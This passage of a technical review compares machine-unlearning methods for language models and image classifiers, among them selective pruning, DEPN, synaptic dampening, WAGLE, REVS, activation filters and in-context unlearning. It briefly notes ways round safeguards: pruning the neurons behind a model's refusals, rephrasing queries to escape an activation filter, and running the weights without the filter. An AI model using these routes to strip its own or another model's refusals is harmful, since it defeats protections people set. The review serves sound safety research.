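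This doesn't change the weights that determine A, and therefore determine which earlier words the model draws on. *LLM Modularity* acknowledges that the method probably misses components that mainly select those words. Pochinkov and Schoots also leave the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back unchanged, because they didn't want to ban particular words in every context.

The researchers tried several refinements, without much success. Some neurons' usual activation is not zero, so setting one to zero can shift the layer's output on all text. To compensate, they added back the neuron's average contribution on the retain set as a constant, but this did not work well for pre-out neurons in early tests. They also suspected that skills might not correspond to single attention neurons, so they used singular value decomposition to rewrite the value and output matrices along different axes.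 This barely changed the model's predictions before pruning, and it did not make the pruning more selective.

### How much programming it removed

The main experiment used Meta's OPT models and its Galactica models for scientific text, EleutherAI's Pythia models, and RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words. The OPT, Galactica and Pythia models ranged from about 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. The forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was general text from the Pile. Accuracy was the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct.

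For every model, accuracy fell further on code than on general text. When OPT-6.7B's accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, its accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. When its accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%, its accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%.

These percentages are relative to the unpruned model. The smaller OPT-1.3B initially predicts about 70% of code tokens and 51% of general tokens correctly. If OPT-6.7B started from similar values, the first point would correspond to about 46% accuracy on code and 49% on general text, and the second to about 14% and 41%. Code is easier to predict than ordinary prose because much of it is repetitive, so the model would predict code almost as well as prose even after losing a third of its accuracy on code.

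A model can often predict the most common tokens in the Python data, such as line breaks, brackets, full stops and the word "import", without understanding the program. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore repeated the analysis without the 50 most common tokens, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's ten most likely. The pruning looked slightly more selective on this measure, so the common tokens do not explain the result.

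But none of these tests checked whether the model could write a program that runs. *LLM Modularity* points out that nobody cares about next-token prediction as a task, and that a small change in it can mean a large change in ability. A model that has lost 35% of its accuracy on code may be useless to a programmer. Likewise, the 5% loss on general text might hide serious damage to some other skill.

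Removing Python while keeping other programming languages is harder than removing code while keeping general text. *LLM Modularity* plotted accuracy on one kind of text against accuracy on the other as pruning progressed, and converted the area under the curve into a separability score. The score is 0% if both accuracies fall at the same rate and approaches 100% if one disappears before the other starts to fall. For code and general text, smaller OPT and Galactica models scored about 45% to 65% and larger ones about 65% to 75%. For Python and other code, smaller models scored 0% to 20% and larger ones 20% to 35%. In the smallest models, selective pruning for Python worked barely better than random deletion.

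This result is not surprising, because Python shares most of its concepts with other programming languages. A dangerous branch of a science may share as much with the rest of its subject, which would make it hard to remove that branch and keep the rest.

### Feed-forward neurons and attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots compared pruning feed-forward neurons with pruning attention neurons. They measured how much more accuracy fell on code than on general text, and compared the largest gaps reached during pruning. On OPT-1.3B, the largest gap was 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. On Pythia-1.4B, the two gaps were almost the same.

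They also calculated the gaps on the stricter measure, without the 50 most common tokens, and added a test in which they deleted whole attention heads:

| Model | Gap after deleting feed-forward neurons | Gap after deleting attention neurons | Gap after deleting whole heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 65.6 | 37.6 | 15.1 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 65.6 | 35.0 | 15.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.7 | 37.4 | 18.9 |

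(OPT and Galactica have identical values in two of the three columns, which would be quite a coincidence and may be a copying error.)

Deleting whole heads was much less selective than deleting single attention neurons, which suggests that neurons in the same head serve different purposes. *LLM Modularity* found that attention neurons in later layers distinguished more sharply between code and general text than those in earlier layers. It proposes that attention does work that many tasks share, such as gathering context, and that feed-forward layers do more specialised work. Pochinkov called this explanation particularly likely to be wrong, and the Pythia results don't fit it well.

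The widest gap is a slightly misleading summary because it tends to occur after heavy pruning. On OPT-6.7B, the gap is 60 percentage points when code has lost 80% and general text 20%. That is twice the gap at an earlier point, where the losses are 35% and 5%, but most people would rather use the model at the earlier point.

### Toxic comments

Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to stop models from writing toxic comments. They used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings from 0 to 1. Comments rated 0.8 or higher formed the forget set, and those rated 0.2 or lower the retain set. To test a model, they had it continue the same provocative opening 1,000 times, then used an automatic classifier to rate the results.

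Pochinkov and Schoots compared their results with task arithmetic, a method by Ilharco and colleagues that fine-tunes a model on toxic text, calculates how each weight changed, and subtracts that change from the original model. When Ilharco and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 0.5. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore pruned GPT-2 Large until its perplexity had risen by the same amount, deleting 6.5% of its attention neurons in steps of 0.5%. They pruned Llama-2-7B in a single step, deleting 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons.

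| Model and treatment | Toxic comments | Mean toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, original (Ilharco's figures) | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| GPT-2 Large, task arithmetic (Ilharco's figures) | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| GPT-2 Large, original | 3.5% | 0.08 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, pruned | 0.3% | 0.02 | 18.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 1.5% | 0.06 | 7.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, pruned | 0.0% | 0.03 | 7.94 |

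The table does not show that pruning beats fine-tuning. Pochinkov and Schoots copied the fine-tuning figures from Ilharco and colleagues rather than running the method themselves, and the two studies obtained different values for the same unpruned model, perhaps partly because Ilharco and colleagues did not specify how much text they used to measure perplexity. Compared with its own baseline, pruning reduced the share of toxic comments by a larger factor (about 12 against 6), but fine-tuning reduced mean toxicity by a larger factor (6 against 4). The difference between 0.3% and 0.8% of 1,000 comments is also only five comments, which could easily be due to chance.

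The Llama result looks better still, since toxic comments disappeared and perplexity hardly moved. The model's score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%, but guessing would give 25%, so the score had little room to fall. Llama also wrote so few toxic comments before pruning that Pochinkov and Schoots had to use a different opening from the one they used for GPT-2.

After a second cut of the same size, the Llama model produced gibberish. Its MMLU score fell to zero and its perplexity rose above 100,000. No comment exceeded the toxicity threshold, but average toxicity rose because the classifier rated the gibberish as more toxic. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second cut removed a few critical feed-forward neurons with very large activations, which affect how the network rescales its numbers between layers. Pruning only attention neurons did not cause a similar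 collapse.

The score formula does not protect such neurons. A neuron with mean activations of 60 on toxic comments and 20 on civil ones scores about 3, roughly the same as a neuron with 0.6 and 0.2, although removing the first could do far more damage. Two small pruning steps can be enough to ruin the model, so anyone using the method has to test it after every step.

### Image classes

The only comparison with a retrained model uses images. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to make a classifier forget one class, "rocket" or "mushroom", from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They compared selective pruning with five other unlearning methods and with retraining, for which they quote results from Foster and colleagues. One of the five, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks weights that matter more for the forget set than for the rest of the data. The table shows some of the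 rocket results, and its last column gives the share of rocket images that a membership inference test judged to be training data.

| Method | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on rockets | Judged to be training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.8% | 93.9% | 98.6% |
| Retrained without rockets | 90.1% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Further training on the other classes | 85.5% | 60.1% | 1.2% |
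| Selective synaptic dampening | 88.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Selective pruning | 89.4% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Selective pruning came very close to the retrained model here and preserved the remaining classes better than any of the five other methods. For mushrooms it again did best on the other classes, with 89.5%, but it still recognised 3.0% of the mushrooms. The membership test picked out 2.8% of the mushrooms, compared with 0.7% for the retrained model.

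This is good evidence that the method can work, but the problem is unusually easy. Every image has one label, and the classes don't overlap. A retrained classifier also scores exactly zero on rockets because nothing in its training rewarded the answer "rocket". No comparable standard exists for programming in a language model. The membership test was also simple: it trains a single classifier for all images and lacks LiRA-Forget's separate baseline for each example.

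### The dropout hypothesis

Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout may explain why feed-forward neurons were so much more selective in OPT and Galactica than in Pythia. OPT and Galactica used dropout in their feed-forward layers during training, while Pythia did not. Dropout sets the activations of a random share of neurons to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesize that this makes each neuron more specific to a task. If so, adding dropout to the attention neurons might make them easier to separate too.

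They cite Pona's *Superposition and Dropout* (2023), a study of very small networks, for support. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns. Deleting a neuron then damages several features at once. Pona found that dropout generally reduced superposition, except when features differed in importance and were often active at the same time.

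Less superposition does not necessarily make neurons more specialised. If only one neuron represents a feature, dropout erases the feature whenever it switches that neuron off. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024), by Marshall and Kirchner, argues that dropout corrupts information both in networks that use one neuron per feature and in networks that use superposition. A network can recover the information if it stores each feature redundantly across several neurons, each of which serves several features. On this account, dropout should encourage neurons to share tasks, the opposite of what Pochinkov and Schoots propose.

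*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two findings. It describes small networks, with hidden layers of 16 to 128 neurons, that learned three simple logical tasks under different amounts of dropout. Dropout reduced the number of features the networks represented by up to half, most sharply in the narrowest networks. The paper suggests that each feature takes up several neurons so that it survives when some are disabled, which leaves room for fewer features. That would explain why Pona saw less superposition without implying that single neurons became specialized. All of this evidence comes from theory or tiny networks, so it can't settle what happens in a model with billions of weights.

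The comparison between OPT and Pythia is also inconclusive, because the models differ in more than dropout. *LLM Modularity* found that OPT had a few neurons that were far more specific to code than any in Galactica, although both models had dropout. It attributed this to OPT's biases, which are mostly negative and keep neurons inactive, or to OPT's use of ReLU where Galactica uses the smoother GeLU function. Such differences could also contribute to the contrast with Pythia. But ReLU cannot be the whole explanation, because Galactica doesn't use it and still showed a large gap between feed-forward and attention neurons.

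A direct test of whether dropout makes the difference would be to prune versions of one model that differ only in how much dropout they had during training. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights at various levels of dropout for a different purpose, and a set of models like that would suit this test.

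Liu and colleagues explain that developers no longer use dropout for large language models, because a model trained for only one pass over its text hardly overfits. If Pochinkov and Schoots are right about dropout, their best results come from a kind of model that developers have stopped making, and Pythia is a better guide to how well the method would work on today's models.

### What the experiments leave open

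Selective pruning depends on having a dataset that captures the unwanted skill. Programming suits the method because code is plentiful and easy to recognise. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that the method could also remove harmful skills such as manipulation, but acknowledge that people will often want to remove an ability they have no dataset for. Manipulative text looks much like ordinary persuasion, so even a good collection of examples might identify many of the same neurons as the retain set.

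The skill must also be separable from the model's other skills, and whether it is depends on the model as well as the skill. The method worked less well on small models and on Pythia, and Pochinkov and Schoots do not know why. Pruning takes little compute, so a developer can test whether it works on a given model, but cannot count on a good result.

Even when pruning sharply reduces a model's accuracy on code, it is unclear what the model has lost. Pochinkov and Schoots raise the possibility, which they did not test, that pruning removes the ability to process text formatted like a program but leaves knowledge of programming principles intact. Such a model would predict source code badly but might still explain in plain English how to write a sorting algorithm.

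They argue that pruning is safer to publish than methods based on fine-tuning, because someone can reverse the fine-tuning to strengthen the unwanted skill. Task arithmetic creates a more toxic model as an intermediate step. Pruning only removes behaviors, but some of the behaviors it could remove are protective. Someone could use a model's refusals of dangerous requests as the forget set and try to prune the neurons that produce them.

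The paper's boldest claim is that pruning is more likely than other ways of controlling a model to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and its experiments on language models do not test it. Low accuracy after pruning could mean that the behaviour is gone or only hidden. *Machine Unlearning Evaluations as Interpretability*, a post that discusses the paper's accuracy measures, notes that a model may still have most of the machinery for a task and lack only one small piece. If that piece is near the end of a long computation, the output will be wrong even though the rest of the computation is intact.

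The anamnesis index measures how quickly an unlearned model relearns. It divides the training time that the unlearned model needs to get back near its original performance by the time a retrained model needs. A value near 1 means that the unlearned model has no advantage in relearning. Pochinkov and Schoots considered this test very interesting but did not run it because of the cost of retraining language models. In 2026, Chen and colleagues first measured how well models pruned with Pochinkov and Schoots's method resist relearning.

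## Other ways to choose what to remove from the network

Selective pruning uses a neuron's activity as evidence of its importance, but a very active neuron can have output weights close to zero, so that deleting it has little effect. Other researchers have looked for stronger evidence, mostly by measuring how much the network's output depends on each of its parts.

### Neurons that raise the probability of private text

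A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number inside the network changes slightly. A program computes the gradients for all the weights at once by running the model forwards and then working backwards through the layers.

Gradients only describe the effect of small changes. Suppose a model gives a certain phone number with 99% probability only because one neuron has an activation of 5. Lowering the activation to 4.9 may leave the probability at 99%, so the gradient is close to zero, even though lowering it to 0 would stop the model from giving the number.

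Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, an early attempt to delete "privacy neurons", avoided this problem by measuring the gradient at m = 20 points between zero and the neuron's normal activation β. For a private text Y that follows a context X, the neuron's score is

$$\text{Att} = \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P(Y \mid X,\ \tfrac{j}{m}\beta)}{\partial w}$$

where w stands for the neuron's activation. The sum approximates an integral, so the score is roughly the amount by which the probability of the private text would fall if someone switched off this neuron alone. Earlier methods for locating facts could only handle one token at a time, which is a problem for names and phone numbers.

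Wu and colleagues trained BERT on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and then set the 200 highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero, about 0.5% of the total. They tested 20 phone numbers that the model had memorised, using a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

Here R is the set of possible numbers, and the rank is the true number's place when the model orders them by probability. Average exposure fell from 15.74 to 9.78, which moves a typical number about 60 times further down the list. Perplexity on other emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. But a BERT model that was not trained on the emails had an exposure of 1.58, so the pruned model still retained a lot of the memorized information.

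Deleting 200 random neurons lowered exposure to 12.48, roughly half the reduction from deleting the chosen neurons, and left perplexity unchanged. Choosing neurons by score therefore worked better than choosing them at random, but much of the reduction did not depend on which neurons were deleted.

The result also depended on the wording of the prompt. In one test, all the phone numbers had followed the words "Contact me at" in training. Pruning lowered exposure from 12.52 to 9.77 with that prompt, but only from 13.41 to 12.96 with "My phone number is" and from 13.04 to 12.84 with "You can call me at". This probably means that the deleted neurons mostly linked "Contact me at" to the numbers, and that the model could still reach the numbers from other phrases. Wu and colleagues instead cite the figures as evidence of robustness, because exposure fell every time.

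DEPN also worked poorly on large deletion requests. To make the model forget 1,000 phone numbers, Wu and colleagues deleted 2,000 neurons, which raised perplexity to 3.81 and reduced exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03.

### Weights that matter more for the forget set

Selective synaptic dampening, one of the methods in the earlier comparison on image classes, works on single weights. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measure each weight's importance with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) writes as an average of squared gradients:

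$$F_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial L(f_\theta(x),y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Squaring matters because two examples can pull a weight in opposite directions, and their gradients would cancel in an ordinary average. With D for the whole training set and D_f for the forget set, the method changes a weight only if F_i(D_f) is more than α times F_i(D). It then multiplies the weight by

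$$\min\left(\lambda\,\frac{F_i(D)}{F_i(D_f)},\ 1\right)$$

The developer chooses α and λ. The comparison uses the whole training set so the developer can calculate F_i(D) once, store it and discard the data.

Foster and colleagues prefer shrinking weights to deleting them because shrinking treats a weight just over the threshold more gently than one far over it. But in most of their experiments on the smaller of two image classifiers, α was 10 and λ was 1, so every weight the method changed lost at least 90% of its size, which is close to pruning. With these settings, a weight that is 11 times as important for the forget set keeps only an eleventh of its size, while one that is 9 times as important keeps all of it.

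When Foster and colleagues removed the class "rocket" from this classifier, the method changed 1.7% of the weights. As in the earlier comparison, accuracy fell to zero on rockets and from 76.3% to 74.5% on the other classes. The procedure took two minutes, compared with half an hour for retraining.

A harder test used a classifier that sorts images into 20 broad categories. A version retrained without any pictures of the sea still put 91.5% of sea pictures in the right category, presumably because it had learned from similar landscapes. The dampened model put only 75.4% in the right category, so dampening had removed more than the sea pictures had contributed.

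The calculation needs the correct label for every example. In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) removed this requirement by measuring how much changing each weight affects the size of the model's output, rather than its error. They too tested the method on image classifiers. According to the original paper, each request permanently damages the model because no later step repairs it, so a developer can process only a limited number of requests.

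A newer method uses gradients in almost the opposite way. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, want companies to be able to delete a person's data immediately, before they unlearn it. Their method, RELOAD, stores the gradient for the whole training set at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient for the retain set later gives the gradient for the missing forget set. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent and then calculates a "knowledge value" for each weight:

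$$KV_i = \frac{|\nabla_i L(D_f)| + \epsilon}{|\nabla_i L(D)| + \epsilon}$$

One method resets the weights with the lowest values to fresh starting values, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. According to the paper's abstract, removing entities from Llama-2-7B this way took less than eight minutes and involved fewer than 7% of the weights.

Dampening selects weights whose gradients are relatively large on the forget set, while RELOAD selects weights whose gradients are relatively small, on the theory that training has already fitted those weights to the forgotten examples. If a weight has a tiny gradient on every forget example, RELOAD is likely to select it and dampening would normally leave it unchanged. The two scores are not exact opposites, however, because RELOAD uses the total gradient, in which gradients from different examples can cancel out.

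Both papers report results close to those of a retrained model. So either at least one of the two scores must be poor at locating the material to be unlearned, or the location must matter less than both theories imply. RELOAD's final fine-tuning could also repair the damage from a bad choice of weights.

### Choosing which weights to fine-tune

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, use gradients to choose weights for fine-tuning and delete none of them. They estimate how the loss on the forget set would change if someone scaled one weight slightly and the network then readjusted to keep its loss on the retain set as low as possible. After several simplifications, the score is

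$$S_i \propto \theta_i\,\nabla_i L_f - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\nabla_i L_r\,\nabla_i L_f$$

The first term estimates the direct effect of scaling the weight. SNIP, an older pruning method, uses only this term. The second term accounts for the readjustment. The constant γ describes how sharply the retain loss curves around the current weights, and the derivation assumes this curvature is the same for every weight.

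The choice of γ changes the method considerably. For TOFU and WMDP, Jia and colleagues set γ to one millionth. This multiplies the second term by a million, so it probably determines the ranking unless the retain-set gradients are tiny. For toxic text they set γ to one million, which makes the second term almost negligible.

They then froze all other weights and applied existing unlearning methods to the selected ones. These are the results for NPO on TOFU with Llama-2-7B:

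| Weights that NPO could change | Forgetting score | Remaining ability |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.245 | 0.904 |
| All | 0.958 | 0.562 |
| A random selection | 0.955 | 0.423 |
| The largest weights | 0.267 | 0.896 |
| WAGLE's selection | 0.960 | 0.619 |

(The forgetting score averages four measures, none of which compares the model with a retrained one.)

Selecting weights at random caused almost as much forgetting as WAGLE's selection, but WAGLE's preserved more of the model's other abilities. Selecting the largest weights worked poorly for forgetting, perhaps because a weight's size is unrelated to the forget set.

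On WMDP, adding WAGLE's selection to NPO raised the model's MMLU score from 37.5% to 50.3%, compared with 58.2% for the original model. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions also fell slightly further, from 33.2% to 30.2%. The main comparison did not include a random selection of weights, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right weights and how much from changing fewer of them.

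### Neurons that promote particular words

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The neuron makes the tokens with the highest scores more likely.

*REVS* (2024) uses these scores to locate private information such as email addresses. It selects neurons that are strongly active and rank a token of the private text highly. It edits these neurons, without deleting them, so that the token falls to a much lower rank. The calculation requires no gradients. In tests on real private information, *REVS* reports better unlearning than six other methods and strong resistance to extraction attempts.

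This is more direct evidence than a neuron's activity, because it connects the neuron to the exact text that should disappear. It is also particularly well suited to defending against attacks that use the logit lens, which converts inner activations into token probabilities in much the same way. An attacker who uses the lens looks at the same quantity that the edit changes. However, the information could still survive in a form that does not resemble those tokens.

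The approach needs a specific string to look for, such as an email address. No short list of tokens identifies a skill like programming, and most tokens in a program also appear in other text.

### Changing activations and blocking answers

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, return to using activations as evidence but object to deleting neurons. They found some neurons in the language model Gemma-2B that responded strongly to both programming keywords and numbers, so deleting such a neuron to remove programming would also harm arithmetic.

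Their first method, Neuron Adjust, records the numbers that enter a neuron's activation function on the forget set and on the retain set, and fits a bell curve to each. While the model is answering a question, the program checks which curve makes the current value v more likely. If it is the forget curve, the program usually replaces v with

$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forget (f) and retain (r) values. The chance of replacement is the forget curve's share of the two likelihoods. For example, if values average 2 on code and 0 on maths, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, a value of 3 becomes −0.5. It was one standard deviation above the average for code and is now one below the average for maths. Li and colleagues apply this to between 0.5% and 3% of neurons, chosen by the difference between the two means.

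The second method, Key Space Detection, considers all the neurons in a layer together. It records their activations at the last token of each forget-set question and defines a box that extends α standard deviations from each neuron's mean activation. If the activations for a new question fall inside the box, the program stops the model and returns the message "Your query is not valid."

In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box of 15 standard deviations held nearly all the maths questions, and no programming questions fell inside it until it exceeded 20 standard deviations. On most tasks, this method reduced performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80%, and on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%. Setting up the methods took less than 15 minutes on one graphics card. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so these figures are somewhat better than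 a typical run would give.

Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection remove nothing from the stored weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the extra code and get the skill back. Neuron Adjust changes how the model computes its answer, so it resembles temporary pruning. Key Space Detection leaves the computation intact and throws away the result. It works like an ordinary filter on questions, except that it reads a layer of the network instead of the text.

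An advantage of the filter over pruning is that a question outside the box gets exactly the answer the original model would have given. But a question counts as inside the box only if every neuron's activation is within its range, and a layer has thousands of neurons, so an unusual phrasing that pushes one of them out of range would escape detection.

Li and colleagues also tested selective pruning. It removed maths and preserved programming, but when they tried to remove programming and preserve maths, the models produced nonsense after losing 0.01% of their neurons, which is a few dozen in a model of this size. They attribute this to neurons that both skills share. Another possibility is that the score selected a few critical neurons with very large activations, which is how Pochinkov and Schoots explained a similar collapse in Llama-2-7B.

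### Removing whole experts

Mixture-of-experts models split each feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This lets a developer remove a larger unit, a whole expert. The developer can count how often the router uses each expert for the forget set, but an expert that is used often is not necessarily specialised in that data.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that specialisation in a subject lies in particular neurons, within and across experts. To test this, it ranked neurons by their importance across subjects and deleted the least important ones from all experts. Six models retained between 90% and 98% of their performance on average when 75% of the experts' neurons were kept, and between 44% and 88% when half were kept. The aim was compression, not unlearning, but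 if an expert contains neurons for several subjects, deleting it will harm performance on all of those subjects.

Removing certain experts damages the whole model. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting three ordinary experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity from 8.70 to 8.71, while deleting a few "super experts" made the model repeat itself and lose its ability to reason. The super experts were largely the same for ordinary prose, maths and code. Scoring experts by comparing the forget set with the retain set should therefore usually avoid removing them, but scoring on the forget set alone might not.

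Removing an expert makes more sense if a developer trained it separately on known data. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) combines separately trained models into one and can later remove an expert. But the rest of the network is an average over all the original models, including the removed one. The paper recommends keeping this average if perfect unlearning is unnecessary, and otherwise using one that changes when a developer removes an expert.

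### What better evidence costs

The methods differ in what they count as evidence and in how much computation they need to collect it:

| Method | Evidence | What it changes | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective pruning | More active on the forget set | Deletes neurons | No |
| DEPN | Raises the probability of private text | Deletes neurons | Yes, at 20 points |
| Selective synaptic dampening | Larger squared gradients on the forget set | Shrinks weights | Yes |
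| RELOAD | Relatively small gradient on the forget set | Resets weights, then fine-tunes | Yes |
| WAGLE | Estimated effect on the forget loss | Fine-tunes selected weights | Yes |
| REVS | Promotes the private tokens | Edits neurons | No |
| Neuron Adjust | Activation typical of the skill | Replaces activations during use | No |
| Key Space Detection | Whole layer typical of the skill | Blocks the answer | No |
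| Expert removal | Router sends the text there | Deletes experts | No |

Activation scores require only a forward pass, so they suit large models and modest hardware. But they measure correlation, and a neuron that is active on code may only detect indentation. Gradients measure an effect on the output, though they also require a backward pass and the memory to store intermediate results.

That effect is also local, which is a particular problem for deletion. Jia and colleagues note that their derivation holds only for small changes to a weight, while deleting a weight changes it by 100%. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes weights in small steps and can correct errors along the way. DEPN's 20 measurements cover the whole range from normal activation to zero, but for only one neuron at a time. Deleting 200 neurons together may have a very different effect from the sum of 200 separate deletions.

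Larger units take less computation to find because there are fewer of them to score, and experts can be scored by counting how often the router selects them. But removing larger units also tends to do more damage. Pochinkov and Schoots found that deleting whole attention heads was much less selective than deleting single attention neurons. Small units can sometimes be scored without gradients. Forget-Retain Pruning, by Chen and colleagues, uses only forward passes to score single weights, multiplying each weight's size by the ratio of its input's activity on the two datasets.

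## Unlearning with altered examples in the prompt

In-context unlearning (ICUL) requires only the ability to send the model text, whereas the methods in the last two sections all work on the inside of the network. Pawelczyk and colleagues published a first version in October 2023 and an extended one at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. They had in mind, for example, a business that has fine-tuned a provider's model on its own records through an API. If a customer asks the business to delete her record, it can pay to repeat the fine-tuning without it, or it can change the text it sends the model.

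ICUL puts deliberately wrong worked examples in the prompt to lower the model's confidence in the answers it learned from the deleted records. People normally include worked examples to get better answers.

### The three steps

1. Take the examples to be forgotten and give each a different label. If there are only two labels, this is the opposite one. If there are more, choose at random among the others.
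2. Add two to six other training examples, chosen at random, with their correct labels.
3. Add the new query and take the model's most likely next token as its answer.

Suppose a film website has fine-tuned a model to sort reviews into positive and negative. One of the training examples was "I checked my watch three times before the credits", with the label "Negative", and its writer now wants it deleted. With four correct examples, the full prompt for a new review could look like this:

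```
Review: I checked my watch three times before the credits. Sentiment: Positive
Review: A warm, funny film with a terrific cast. Sentiment: Positive
Review: The plot collapses halfway through. Sentiment: Negative
Review: Two hours of noise. Sentiment: Negative
Review: I would happily see it again tomorrow. Sentiment: Positive
Review: The songs are better than the trailer suggests. Sentiment:
```

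The first line is the deleted review with the wrong label, and the model completes the last line. The website puts the same five lines before every query. For question answering, Pawelczyk and colleagues replace the answer to each question to be forgotten with a random answer from elsewhere in the dataset. In a dataset of personal details, this would attribute one person's details to another.

### Why a wrong label helps

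Fine-tuning on an example usually leaves a model more confident in that example's label than it would otherwise be, and LiRA-Forget, the membership test described earlier, looks for a difference of this kind. For an example with the correct label y, the test measures confidence as

$$\phi = \log \frac{p_y}{\sum_{y' \neq y} p_{y'}}$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. Say the website's model gives "Negative" a probability of 97% for the watch review, which makes φ about 3.5. A model that never saw the review might give it 80%, or 1.4. (These figures are invented.) The aim is to bring 3.5 down to about 1.4, and not to make the model get the review wrong.

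When someone submits the watch review, the prompt contains the same text followed by "Positive". Language models tend to continue a repeated passage the same way as before, so the prompt pushes the model toward "Positive" and away from what it learned in training. For any other review, the mislabeled review is only one of several examples and should have much less effect.

The pull can also be too strong. If the probability of "Negative" drops to 40%, φ is about −0.4, and a tester can recognise the model by its unnaturally low confidence. The correct examples counteract this by showing the model that labels in this prompt generally fit the text. If the model overshoots, an operator can add more of them.

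This is an intuition, not a derivation. The method doesn't calculate how far the confidence should fall, and the right amount differs between examples. A retrained model might give 99% to the label of a furious review and 60% to the label of an ambiguous one, but the operator has only one setting for both, the number of correct examples.

### Results against gradient ascent

Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned Bloom models of several sizes and Llama-2-7B on samples of 25,000 examples. The tasks were judging film and product reviews, sorting news articles into four subjects, and answering questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They then deleted 1, 5, 10 or 20 examples and ran LiRA-Forget with ten shadow models.

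The main experiment compared ICUL with gradient ascent, which needs access to the weights, on a Bloom model with 1.1 billion weights. At a false positive rate of 1%, the tester recognised fewer of the models unlearned with ICUL than with gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons. Gradient ascent left more of a trace than not unlearning at all with 5 or 10 deletions, and less of a trace with 20, but at 20 its accuracy on new examples dropped sharply. ICUL's accuracy stayed about the same regardless of the number of deletions, though gradient ascent was more accurate when there were few.

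This is a fairly low bar, because the comparison left out NPO and the versions of gradient ascent that add training on the retain set. ICUL also had three chances in each comparison, because the researchers reported the best result from two, four and six correct examples. (They gave gradient ascent the same advantage, with four learning rates.)

The first version of the paper gives exact figures for a single deletion from a model of the same size. The table shows how often the tester recognised a model at a false positive rate of 1%, so a perfect method would score 1%. The figure in brackets is the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises the tester's performance over all false positive rates and would be 0.5 for guessing.

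| Reviews | Nothing done | ICUL | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3.0% (0.557) | 1.1% (0.522) | 1.7% (0.674) |
| Yelp | 3.4% (0.558) | 0.9% (0.509) | 1.8% (0.679) |
| SST-2 (films) | 3.1% (0.584) | 1.3% (0.530) | 1.4% (0.594) |

ICUL comes close to the ideal in every row, but there was little to remove. Even without unlearning, the tester picked out only about 3% of the examples the model had trained on, because the model had gone through the data just once. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing is a perfectly reasonable strategy if a tester can't tell before unlearning whether an example was in the training data. A record that a model has memorised word for word would be a harder case.

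Accuracy on the film reviews shows what the prompt does to everything else:

| | Training data | Forgotten reviews | New reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | 96.6% | 96.6% | 92.0% |
| ICUL, six correct examples | 92.5% | 90.3% | 88.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 96.5% | 86.0% | 91.9% |

A model retrained without the forgotten reviews would not have seen them before, so it should get about 92% of them right. ICUL comes closer to this than gradient ascent, which lowers accuracy too far. But ICUL's accuracy also fell by about four points on the training data in general and on new reviews, so roughly two thirds of its fall on the forgotten reviews was a general decline. On Amazon reviews, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on the forgotten reviews and by 1.2 on the training data, so almost all of the fall was general.

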